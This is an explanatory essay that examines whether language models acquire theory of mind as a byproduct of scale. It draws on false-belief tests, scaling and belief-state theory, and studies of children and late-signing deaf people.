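# Whether theory of mind emerges in language models as a byproduct of scale

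## What theory of mind is and how it is tested in language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. A person who sees a colleague rummage in an empty drawer, and concludes that the colleague thinks the keys are in it, is using theory of mind. Psychologists have tested apes and children for it for almost fifty years. In 2023 researchers began to dispute whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have it. Some models correctly answered the kind of question psychologists ask children, although developers had trained them mainly to predict text. Some researchers suggested that theory of mind emerges as a byproduct once a model is large enough and has learned from enough human writing. Others replied that the models had learned cues that happen to produce the right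 answers.

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They defined having a theory of mind as imputing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, so they have to be inferred, and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videos of a person trying to get bananas that were out of reach, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed to the actor a wish for the bananas and some knowledge of how to get them. They also considered that she might have learned by association, having met similar situations before, and picked the picture that completed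 a familiar sequence. They admitted that the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations. The debate on language models involves the same two explanations, which are harder to tell apart there because developers train these models to complete sequences.

### The two standard false-belief tasks

Most tests of theory of mind use false beliefs, because a respondent can correctly answer a question about a true belief just by reporting the facts. A false-belief task is a story in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue, followed by a question whose answer depends on that belief rather than on the facts.

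The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known form, unexpected transfer, in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back, and the right answer is the cupboard. According to the original abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, against 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since the 4–6-year-olds failed to remember the original location in only about a fifth of the cases where they made errors. A later version with two dolls, Sally and Anne, has the same structure, and much of the writing on language models uses its name.

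Later work put the change somewhat earlier. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children answer half of the questions correctly at 44 months and about three quarters a year later. Below about 41 months they do worse than chance, because they tend to name the place where the chocolate really is.

In the other standard form, unexpected contents, the character wrongly assumes that a container holds what its packaging suggests. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer introduced it in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987) with a box of Smarties, a brand of sweets. In a common variant, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and then has to say what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think it holds. Children find the two forms equally hard, according to Wellman and colleagues.

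Both forms are easy to put in writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave models a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label without opening it. The model then has to complete two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of. The correct completion is "popcorn", which checks that the model has the facts of the story right. In the second, Sam phones a friend to say what she has found a bag full of. The correct completion is "chocolate", because it depends on her belief. The story contains both words equally often, so counting them doesn't help the model choose.

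### Why a true-belief control is necessary

A respondent can get every false-belief question right by assuming that the character is always wrong, or by always naming the place where the character first put the object. Such rules are shortcuts, surface patterns that let a respondent answer test questions correctly without tracking beliefs. To detect them, researchers add true-belief controls, which are the same stories minimally changed so that the character's belief is correct.

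In another of Kosinski's stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. John then comes home to play with the cat. In one control, John is still in the room and watches the move. In another, Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket. In a third version, Mark phones John and tells him about the move. The table shows four simple rules applied to these stories.

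| Rule for completing "John will look for the cat in the..." | Cat moved while John is away (answer: basket) | John watches the move (box) | Cat put back in the basket (basket) | Mark tells John of the move (box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the cat is | wrong | right | right | right |
| Name the place where the cat is not | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Name the place where John put the cat | right | wrong | right | wrong |
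| If John was away while Mark handled the cat, name the place where John put it; otherwise the place where it is | right | right | right | wrong |

The rule in the bottom row gives the right answer for every story except the phone call, so it would have passed a study that lacked that story. More elaborate rules could answer all four stories correctly, and controls only exclude the shortcuts that somebody thought of. Even so, when Kosinski added controls to his study, the share of tasks solved by one of the GPT-3 models fell from 60% to 20%.

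The controls test whether a model's answers change correctly with what a character has seen or heard. This behaviour can be called belief tracking, whatever produces it.

Failing a true-belief control is hard to interpret, as studies of children show. Psychologists first used true-belief stories to check that children under four, who fail the false-belief task, could follow the plot. Those children pass, but *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes findings from several laboratories that children begin to fail the true-belief version at about the age they begin to pass the false-belief one, and recover only at eight to ten. The psychologist William Fabricius takes this to mean that children of four and five lack a concept of belief and instead use the crude rule that someone who cannot see an object doesn't know about it and will act wrongly.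 In many true-belief stories, the character watches the object being moved, leaves, and returns when it is out of sight, so children using this rule would expect the character to make a mistake.

Schidelko and Rakoczy argue instead that the true-belief question is so trivial that children suspect a catch. They tested 165 children aged four to seven, and in some stories they added a second character with a false belief, which gave a reason to ask about the first character's true belief. The children then did well on both the true-belief and false-belief questions. Fabricius replied that this result came only from the oldest children. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that among children who had already passed a false-belief test, every age group got at least 75% right. Their argument about the stories with a second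 character seems stronger than Fabricius's, though they concede that the analysis was exploratory and that the main comparison gave both sides some support.

A language model could have learned a similar expectation from human conversation, where people seldom ask what someone believes unless that person might be wrong. Failing a control is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't track beliefs reliably, but weaker evidence about the reason it doesn't.

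### What a language model is, and two ways to test one

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "John will look for the cat in the", a model might give 0.6 to "basket", 0.3 to "box" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation.

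The probabilities come from training on next-word prediction, a procedure that does not refer to characters or beliefs. A training program runs through a vast collection of text and, at each position, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that follows. The penalty is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 if *p* is one half and 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by tiny amounts that lower the average penalty.

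A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Kosinski lists GPT-1 at 117 million parameters, the largest GPT-3 models at an estimated 175 billion, and GPT-4 as unknown. Developers also choose how much text to train a model on, measured in tokens. Compute, the total arithmetic that training takes, is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

A model trained only to predict the next word is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which is further training on sample instructions with good responses, on human judgements of which of two answers is better, or on problems where correct reasoning earns a reward. Commercial chatbots have gone through post-training, so their test scores reflect more than training in next-word prediction.

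Researchers can test a model by comparing the probabilities of two completions. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) stop the text just before the name of a place and compute the probabilities of the object's original and final locations. The more likely location counts as the model's answer. This method works on base models, needs no judge, and detects a preference even when neither word is the most likely continuation. But it requires access to the probabilities, which not every company provides, and it allows only two answers, so random guessing scores 50%.

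The alternative is to ask a question in ordinary words and grade the answer. This suits chatbots and lets a model write out some reasoning first. But grading is laborious because a correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Popcorn" or "The bag contains popcorn." Kosinski, who had hundreds of thousands of responses to evaluate, compromised by having the models write a continuation and scoring its first word.

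Whatever the method, a model can favor a word for reasons unrelated to the story. When Kosinski gave ChatGPT-4 no information about where the cat was, it had John go to the box in 61% of its continuations and to the basket in 31%. To control for this, he ran every story a second time with the two places swapped, so that the bias helps the model in one version and hurts it in the other.

### Byproduct, scale and three separate claims

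An ability is a byproduct of training if developers train a model for some other goal and the ability arises because it helps with that goal. Kosinski hypothesises that theory of mind may have arisen in this way. Human writing often describes people with differing beliefs, and a model that can infer who believes what should predict such writing better. The hypothesis therefore includes learning from stories about mistaken characters, but not memorising the tests. Papers and textbooks have retold the stories of Maxi and Sally many times, so a model's training data may include them together with the answers, a problem that researchers call contamination. Kosinski used newly written stories for this reason.

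Scale covers parameters, data and compute. These usually grow together, since a bigger model can make use of more text, and training compute depends on both model size and the amount of text. Comparing an old, small model with a new, large one therefore cannot show which of the three mattered, and commercial models usually differ in post-training as well.

With this vocabulary it is possible to pull apart three claims that often run together:

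1. Language models pass belief tests, controls included.
2. Scale and human text are the cause.
3. What the models have learned is a mental model: an internal structure that represents who believes what, stays coherent, and serves many different questions and situations.

Passing a test is weak evidence of where the ability came from. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example based on the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal. Subjects that see their reflection and touch their own forehead are taken to recognise themselves. But a robot built with the single rule of raising its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would also pass. Similarly, a programmer could solve the cat story with a few lines of code that search the text for the last place where John saw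 the cat or heard that it was. That program would get all four columns of the table right without scale or training on human text.

Scale and human text can also raise test scores without producing a mental model. Across 17 open models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on false-belief stories but less accurate on true-belief ones. If the verb in phrases like "John thinks" often signals a mistake in human writing, and larger models have learned this association more thoroughly, then size and text would fully explain the better false-belief scores. Kouwenhoven and colleagues favour an account of this kind, but caution that such an association could coexist with genuine reasoning about beliefs and interfere with it.

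Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to ambiguity about what it means to "have" theory of mind. Favourable studies mostly show that a model's answers match people's, while unfavourable ones mostly ask whether the model reaches its answers as people do. The claim about a mental model requires more than matching answers but less than human-like computation. A network that kept a coherent account of who believes what would have a mental model, even if it did so by means that no brain uses.

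## Why predicting the next word could reward tracking beliefs

The argument that theory of mind could arise as a byproduct of next-word prediction has four premises:

1. Human writing is full of characters who believe different things.
2. What those characters say and do next depends on what they believe.
3. A model that tracks their beliefs therefore predicts the text better, which gives it a lower loss (the average penalty for poor predictions).
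4. Training changes a model in whatever ways lower its loss.

If all four premises hold, enough training on enough text should produce belief tracking, although no developer set out to produce it. It is hard to dispute that people in novels, news reports and online arguments disagree or lack some fact, or that a character who thinks the cat is in the basket will look for it there. The rest of the argument needs more care, because a model might predict the same words without tracking beliefs.

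Kosinski claims only that theory of mind may have emerged in this way. His example of a sentence that requires theory of mind is "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", where a reader has to recognize that Akasha may be miserable. He also cites precedents, such as image-processing networks that learned to count without anyone intending it.

Kosinski has since made a stronger claim. According to Dolan (2025), in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, he now holds that people draw on reasoning, personality and emotion when they produce language, so a model that predicts their words "must model these processes". This argument needs the extra premise that no simpler method predicts human language equally well, because accurate prediction doesn't generally require a model of the cause. A shopkeeper can predict which newspaper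 a customer will buy tomorrow without knowing why he reads it.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar case in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4 was released. In the unofficial transcript, Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that as a model gets better at predicting the next word, its understanding of the text increases. NVIDIA's account of the talk, *AI Opener* (2023), reports his general point that such a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people's thoughts and feelings could be deduced from next-token prediction.

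To be sure of the culprit's name in a detective novel, a reader has to work out who knew what and who lied. But a reader who has followed none of the clues can still beat a random guess if they have read enough such novels to know that the police seldom arrest the culprit first.

### Inferring the author behind a text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a more precise version of the argument. In its simple account of writing, a writer has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, uses these to form an intention to communicate something, and produces words from that intention. A language model receives only the words during training. Andreas claims that models still sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people in the text, and that these representations influence what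 the model writes next.

Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one list of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and contains ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling who wrote them. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to identify the author's type from the activity at the fifth token. It was right 98% of the time. If each token is one proposition and the two lists are equally long and don't overlap, an ideal observer would also be right 98% of the time, so the network's activity encoded almost everything that could be inferred about the author's type. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average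 for one type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type.

The network learned about authors because an author's identity affects every proposition that follows. Product reviews have a similar structure, and Andreas describes an earlier experiment in which researchers at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. Although the training data contained no ratings, a single unit came to indicate whether the reviewer was pleased. Its accuracy was 92% on a separate set of film reviews. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

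Andreas also reviews a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered about 38% truthfully after a neutral introduction, 58% after one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and below 20% after one full of conspiracy theories. The models' answers therefore depended on what sort of author the text seemed to have.

All of this concerns the author, whereas a false-belief task is about a character whose belief contradicts what the author has just said. Andreas gives a few examples involving characters, written by a version of GPT-3. In one, Pat watches somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt introduced Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that she predicted they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said she had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that she predicted the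 ball would land first. This is suggestive, but a model could produce both continuations by having learned that physicists in stories are right about physics and newcomers are wrong. Andreas describes his evidence as narrow slices of belief and desire useful for specific tasks.

### How much a model gains from tracking beliefs

Whether a review is favourable affects almost every sentence in it. A character's false belief may affect only a few words in a whole book, and the loss formula shows how much that matters. If *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) is the probability that a model gives to the word at position *i* after reading the words before it, the average loss over *N* words is

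*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Researchers call this quantity cross-entropy. It is the training penalty averaged over the text. Logarithms here are base 2, so the unit is the bit, and a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit.

In Sam's phone call about the mislabelled bag of popcorn, the right word is "chocolate". As an illustration, a model that ignores Sam's belief and predicts from the bag's actual contents might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.1, a loss of 3.32 bits. A model that tracks the belief might give it 0.9, a loss of 0.15 bits. Tracking Sam's belief would then reduce the loss by 3.17 bits, which is a large gain for one word.

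But if one word in 100,000 is of this kind, the average loss falls by only about 0.00003 bits per word. Predicting commas slightly better, so that the loss falls by a hundredth of a bit on one word in a hundred, would lower the average three times as much. In Sutskever's detective novel example, a model that considers six suspects equally likely has a loss of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, on the culprit's name, while a model that has solved the murder with certainty has none. Averaged over a novel of 80,000 words, the difference is again about 0.00003 bits per word.

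The rate of one in 100,000 is a guess, and the true rate depends on which words one counts. People mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer, so words that depend in some way on a speaker's knowledge may be common. It is surely much rarer for a word to depend on a belief that contradicts the facts of the story and to be unpredictable from simpler clues.

At the assumed rate, a trillion words of training text contain ten million words on which a model that doesn't track beliefs incurs the extra 3.17 bits of loss, and each of them pushes the parameters a little towards belief tracking. But a model has a limited number of parameters, and many other skills lower the loss by more. If the byproduct argument is right, belief tracking should therefore appear late in training and in large models. The resulting drop in average loss, 0.00003 bits, would be too small to notice in the loss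 curve.

### Why rarer skills should come later

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal model. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They proposed three hypotheses:

- What a network learns consists of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or hasn't.
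- Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequencies with which quanta help follow a power law. The *k*-th quantum in the order of learning helps to predict a share of words proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1), where *α* is a positive constant.

The smooth loss curve is then an average over many small jumps. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice the size can hold twice as many quanta. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to its frequency.

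They estimated *α* at 0.083 from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. With that value, the formula implies that a skill that helps with one word in 100,000 would be about the 4,000th learned, and a skill that helps with one word in a million about the 33,000th. The rarer skill would need roughly eight times as many parameters and ten times as many training steps. The formula is too simple to provide forecasts, but these numbers show why an error in the guessed rate matters so much. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could predict when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. For belief tracking, that would mean counting the words whose prediction depends on it.

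The model worked well on an artificial problem designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle, some of which appeared far more often than others. Each version asks whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones is odd or even. The networks learned the versions roughly from most to least frequent. They learned each one fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

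The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped words by which of Pythia's parameters seemed to matter for predicting them, and treated each group as a rough stand-in for a quantum. If their model is right, group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits their model but doesn't confirm it. For most words, predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these words depend on several quanta, but concede it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and concludes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. On that view, belief tracking would still develop late, but gradually.

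Michaud and colleagues also treat quanta as independent of one another, though they think a hierarchy might be more realistic. Belief tracking is a good example, because a model can hardly follow where John thinks the cat is before it can follow where the cat is and who is in the room. The model would then learn belief tracking only after those skills, even if belief tracking would often help it predict text. Researchers can check the timing directly by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

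### Shortcuts that earn most of the gain

A model that tracks Sam's belief saves 3.17 bits compared with one that ignores it. But a model could instead have learned a rule such as "people repeat the label they read". Kosinski raises this possibility, noting that mentioning Sam and the label in the same sentence may be enough to make a respondent quote the label.

Suppose a body of text contains 100 passages in which a character says what is inside a mislabelled container. In 90 of them, she has only read the label. In the other 10, she has also looked inside, or somebody has told her what is there. If each model gives a probability of 0.9 to the word it favours, the losses in bits are as follows.

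| What the model favours | Character has only read the label (90 passages) | Character knows the contents (10 passages) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real contents | 3.32 | 0.15 | 3.00 |
| The label | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Whatever the character believes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rule about labels improves prediction by 89% as much as belief tracking does. In the far more numerous passages about correctly labelled containers, both lead to the same word. A model that has already learned the rule can gain only another 0.32 bits per passage by tracking beliefs, compared with 2.85 bits for a model that started by naming the contents. In the terms of Michaud and colleagues, the shortcut makes belief tracking less useful and so moves it later in the order of learning.

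This result depends heavily on the mix of passages. If only 60 of the 100 characters had no information beyond the label, the best version of the rule would give the label a probability of 0.6 and achieve 57% of the full gain.

A text can distinguish belief tracking from the rule that characters believe the labels they read only if a character reads a false label and knows it is false. Two of Kosinski's controls do this. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label. In the other, a cousin phones to tell her that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes him. A third control can't distinguish the two because the label correctly describes the contents. ChatGPT-4 completed Sam's sentence correctly in almost every run after the cousin's call, but when she had looked inside, it still wrote "chocolate" in 11.5% of runs. The label seems to have slightly influenced its answers, although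 one story is limited evidence. Ordinary fiction also includes characters who know a label is false, for example because they filled the bag themselves, but a model may see few of them in training.

Andreas gives a further reason to doubt that training will find the general solution. He treats a writer's beliefs as hidden variables, and the training data contain no examples of their correct values. Decades of research on learning grammar from raw text have shown that programs without such examples often settle on the wrong hidden structure, even when researchers constrain them much more tightly than a neural network. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) is consistent with this concern because it describes learning as a series of moves from one heuristic to a better one, with no guarantee that the last one is general.

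Defenders of the byproduct argument can reply that human writing is too varied for such shortcuts to work for long. The rule about labels is useless when a character has misheard a name or slept through a phone call. Suppose there are ten ways to form a belief, ten ways to miss a change and ten ways a character's actions can reveal a belief. Handling every combination separately would take 1,000 shortcuts, while a general solution could combine about 30 parts. Michaud and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic. A model could memorise the answer to 2534 + 7261, but there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so learning to add is far more efficient.

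The quantization model strengthens the reply. If each of the 1,000 shortcuts helps with one word in 100 million, a general skill that replaces them all helps with one in 100,000. A language model would then learn the general skill long before most of the shortcuts.

Some situations are more common in stories than others. If a few of them account for most of the words that depend on characters' beliefs, a model can get most of the improvement in prediction from a few shortcuts, and it will learn those first. The argument that prediction rewards belief tracking therefore seems strongest for very large models trained on a great deal of text. They have already learned the common shortcuts, so their remaining errors are mostly in unusual situations, where a general skill helps. The argument gives little reason to expect belief tracking in small models. Even a large model might use shortcuts in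 familiar situations and a partly general skill elsewhere, which is one reason researchers test models on altered stories.

### When prediction requires keeping track of hidden states

Computational mechanics, a branch of mathematics, studies what any perfect predictor has to keep track of. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied it to transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They assume that text comes from a source with hidden states, which nobody can observe directly but that influence what comes next. A perfect predictor has to keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every token. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. The term refers to the predictor's uncertainty about the source, not to what a character believes.

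If *η* is the current list of probabilities, the new list after token *x* is

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability, for every pair of hidden states, that the source produces *x* while moving from the first to the second. **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In one of their examples, a source repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the next digit is the random one. An observer who sees "10" can't tell which of two points in the pattern the source has reached. Both should give 0 and 1 equal odds for the next digit. For the digit after that, the first observer should be certain of 0, while the second should give 1 a probability of three quarters. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same because their next-digit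 odds match would do worse one step later.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers distinguish cases that give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. They trained a transformer on a source that produces two random digits followed by a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An ideal observer of this source moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token odds. The researchers then measured the distances between these states in the network's internal activity. Distances between the ideal belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in those measurements, while differences in next-token odds accounted for only 31%. The network had therefore retained information that would matter only for predicting later tokens.

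The same reasoning applies to the story of John's cat. Just after Mark moves the cat, the next few words may be the same whether or not John is in the room. But whether he was there matters when he comes home, perhaps pages later, so an ideal predictor has to keep track of it. If authors use what John knows to decide what he does, his belief is part of the hidden state of the source. This reasoning is the best theoretical support for the byproduct argument, because it explains how training a model to predict one word at a time can reward tracking something over a long stretch of text.

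*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up, describes the result as showing that transformers which minimise next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the entire future. This holds for a model that has reached the lowest possible loss, but real language models never do. In the example above, a model could miss every false belief and its loss would rise by 0.00003 bits per word. Shai and colleagues trained small networks on sources with a handful of hidden states, all of which constantly mattered for prediction. A transformer can also look back at earlier words, so it could wait until the question comes up to work out where John was, instead of keeping track all along.

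More recent theory gives further reason for caution. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that a compact summary of the past is enough for the best possible next-token prediction. It also describes how such a summary can change without affecting the output layer's predictions, so good predictions don't fully determine what is inside the model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second training goal, in which the network must be able to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token. This goal would have little purpose if next-word prediction reliably produced compact models of the world by itself.

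Other theorists have asked whether a system can succeed through shortcuts alone. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a fully observable environment, an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how the environment responds to actions. Their proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals and uses its choices to recover the probabilities of events in the environment. They also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain such a model, even if it performs perfectly, because its choices reveal nothing definite about those probabilities.

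Training scores language models one word at a time, but that is not enough to place them in the second group, because the theorem is about agents that only choose an action, whereas a language model gives probabilities for every possible next word. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, so it has nothing to remember, while a story leaves the reader to infer John's belief. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the positive result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though the model that can be recovered from the latter is less accurate. Seeing only part of the environment is somewhat closer to reading a story, but the result still concerns agents with goals.

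The part of this work that bears most directly on false beliefs is about rare events. Richens and colleagues give an upper limit on the error in the recovered model. For an event with probability *P*, and an agent that fails at most a share *δ* of the time (compared with the best possible agent) on goals of up to *n* steps, the limit is

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For a perfect agent and goals of up to 51 steps, the limit is 0.1 when the event has a probability of one half. When the probability is 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the guarantee does not rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible. If something similar holds for text, a language model could predict most stories very well and still have learned little about the few in which a character is mistaken.

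## What studies of children say about learning belief reasoning from language

Theoretical arguments don't settle whether a network trained to predict text will learn to track beliefs, so researchers also look to children. Most children start to pass false-belief tasks at around four, when their sentences are becoming complex. If exposure to language is what enables them to pass, it is more plausible that a model could learn belief tracking from text. The comparison gives little support to the byproduct argument if language only lets children show an understanding they gained elsewhere, for example by watching people.

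Even if having more language helps children learn to reason about beliefs sooner or better, language alone may not be sufficient, because children also see, play with others and have human brains. It would be sufficient if a learner with only language also learned to reason about beliefs.

### How closely language and false-belief scores are related

The meta-analysis *Language and Theory of Mind* (Milligan, Astington and Dack, 2007) pooled 104 studies of almost 9,000 children under seven. Children with better language did better on false-belief tasks, even after the analysis controlled for age. The strength of the link depended on what the language test measured. According to the summary of these results in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025), the number of words a child understands accounted for 12% of the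 variation in false-belief scores (a correlation of 0.35), general language ability for 27% and syntax for 29%. Memory for sentences about what somebody said accounted for 44% (a correlation of 0.66), though fewer studies had tested it.

A correlation between language and theory of mind doesn't show which leads to the other. Studies that test the same children repeatedly mostly suggest that language is the cause. In one study described in *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech*, early language, particularly syntax, predicted later theory of mind after the researchers controlled for earlier theory of mind, but early theory of mind did not predict later language. Other studies have found influence in both directions, and *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* concludes that language has the stronger effect.

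A more basic problem is that children need language to follow the test. A meta-analysis by Nilsson and Jensen de López, summarised in Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* (2016), covered 17 studies and 745 children aged four to twelve. Children with a language impairment scored almost one standard deviation below others of their age on theory of mind tests. But according to *Theory of Mind Deficits and Social Emotional Functioning in Preschoolers*, several studies found that young children with such impairments can pass false-belief tasks when the wording is simple and struggle only when it is complex. At least part of their difficulty may therefore be in understanding the story and the question.

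### Deaf children who learn language late

Deaf children offer a better test, because many of them learn language late for reasons unrelated to how they think. Gagne and Coppola (2017) point out in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* that 90% to 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and that few of those parents become fluent. Tager-Flusberg (2011) writes in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* that deaf children without exposure to sign language don't pass false-belief tasks until about age nine or ten.

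Researchers have used tasks with almost no words to check whether wording explains the delay. In one, a child sees a picture of a boy whose fishing rod is bending, then lifts a flap and finds a boot on the hook. The child then chooses a picture of a fish, a boot or a bird for the boy's thought bubble. Deaf children with delayed language also do badly on these tasks. De Villiers and her colleagues found that such children matched hearing children on games of deception and on executive function, which includes the ability to hold back an impulsive answer. Their difficulty was therefore fairly specific to beliefs.

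Deaf children whose deaf parents sign to them from birth do better on picture tasks than late signers do, even after adjustment for grammar, spatial ability and executive function, so deafness itself doesn't seem to be the cause of late signers' lower scores. The evidence on older people is less clear. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which early signers did no better than the others on advanced tasks. But that group was small, and the analysis included participants who had failed the control questions.

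### Adults without a full language

The most striking evidence comes from Nicaragua, where a new sign language emerged in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A school in Managua brought together deaf children who had no common language, and this first cohort created a simple system of signs. Children who arrived later developed it into a full language. The older signers therefore had more life experience but a more limited language.

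Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested eight signers from the first cohort and ten from the second in 2001, and returned in 2003. They showed the signers short videos designed to prompt talk about mental states and counted signs such as "think" and "know". They also gave them an unexpected-transfer story in pictures, described in Scientific American, in which a boy leaves a toy and another boy moves it. The signers had to choose the final picture, which showed the first boy coming back and looking either where he left the toy or in its new place.

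In the first round, only signers who used signs for mental states passed, and Tager-Flusberg reports that all of them belonged to the second cohort. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs from the younger ones and could pass too. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language, beyond social experience, drives a mature theory of mind to develop. The change over time makes this stronger evidence than a single comparison of the cohorts. But nobody assigned the older signers to learn new signs, and those who did had presumably also had more conversations about what people think. Tager-Flusberg notes that the study couldn't determine which aspect of language mattered.

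Gagne and Coppola studied four deaf adults, aged 26 to 35, who had never acquired a conventional language. These adults communicated with their hearing families through homesign, a system of gestures that each had developed at home. For comparison, Gagne and Coppola tested six signers from the first Nicaraguan cohort and eight hearing Spanish speakers who, like the homesigners, had little or no schooling.

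Participants first experienced a false belief themselves. They chose the best of three plates, holding one, two and four cookies, and discovered that the four cookies were fake. They then earned money for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. A second test used a matchbox with a key inside.

| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
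| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners consistently predicted that the newcomer would act on the facts and take the two real cookies, the kind of mistake three-year-olds make. But the homesigners could work out what another person sees from across a table, and remember what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. From decades of watching people, they had apparently learned a good deal about what others see, but not how to predict what someone with a false belief will do.

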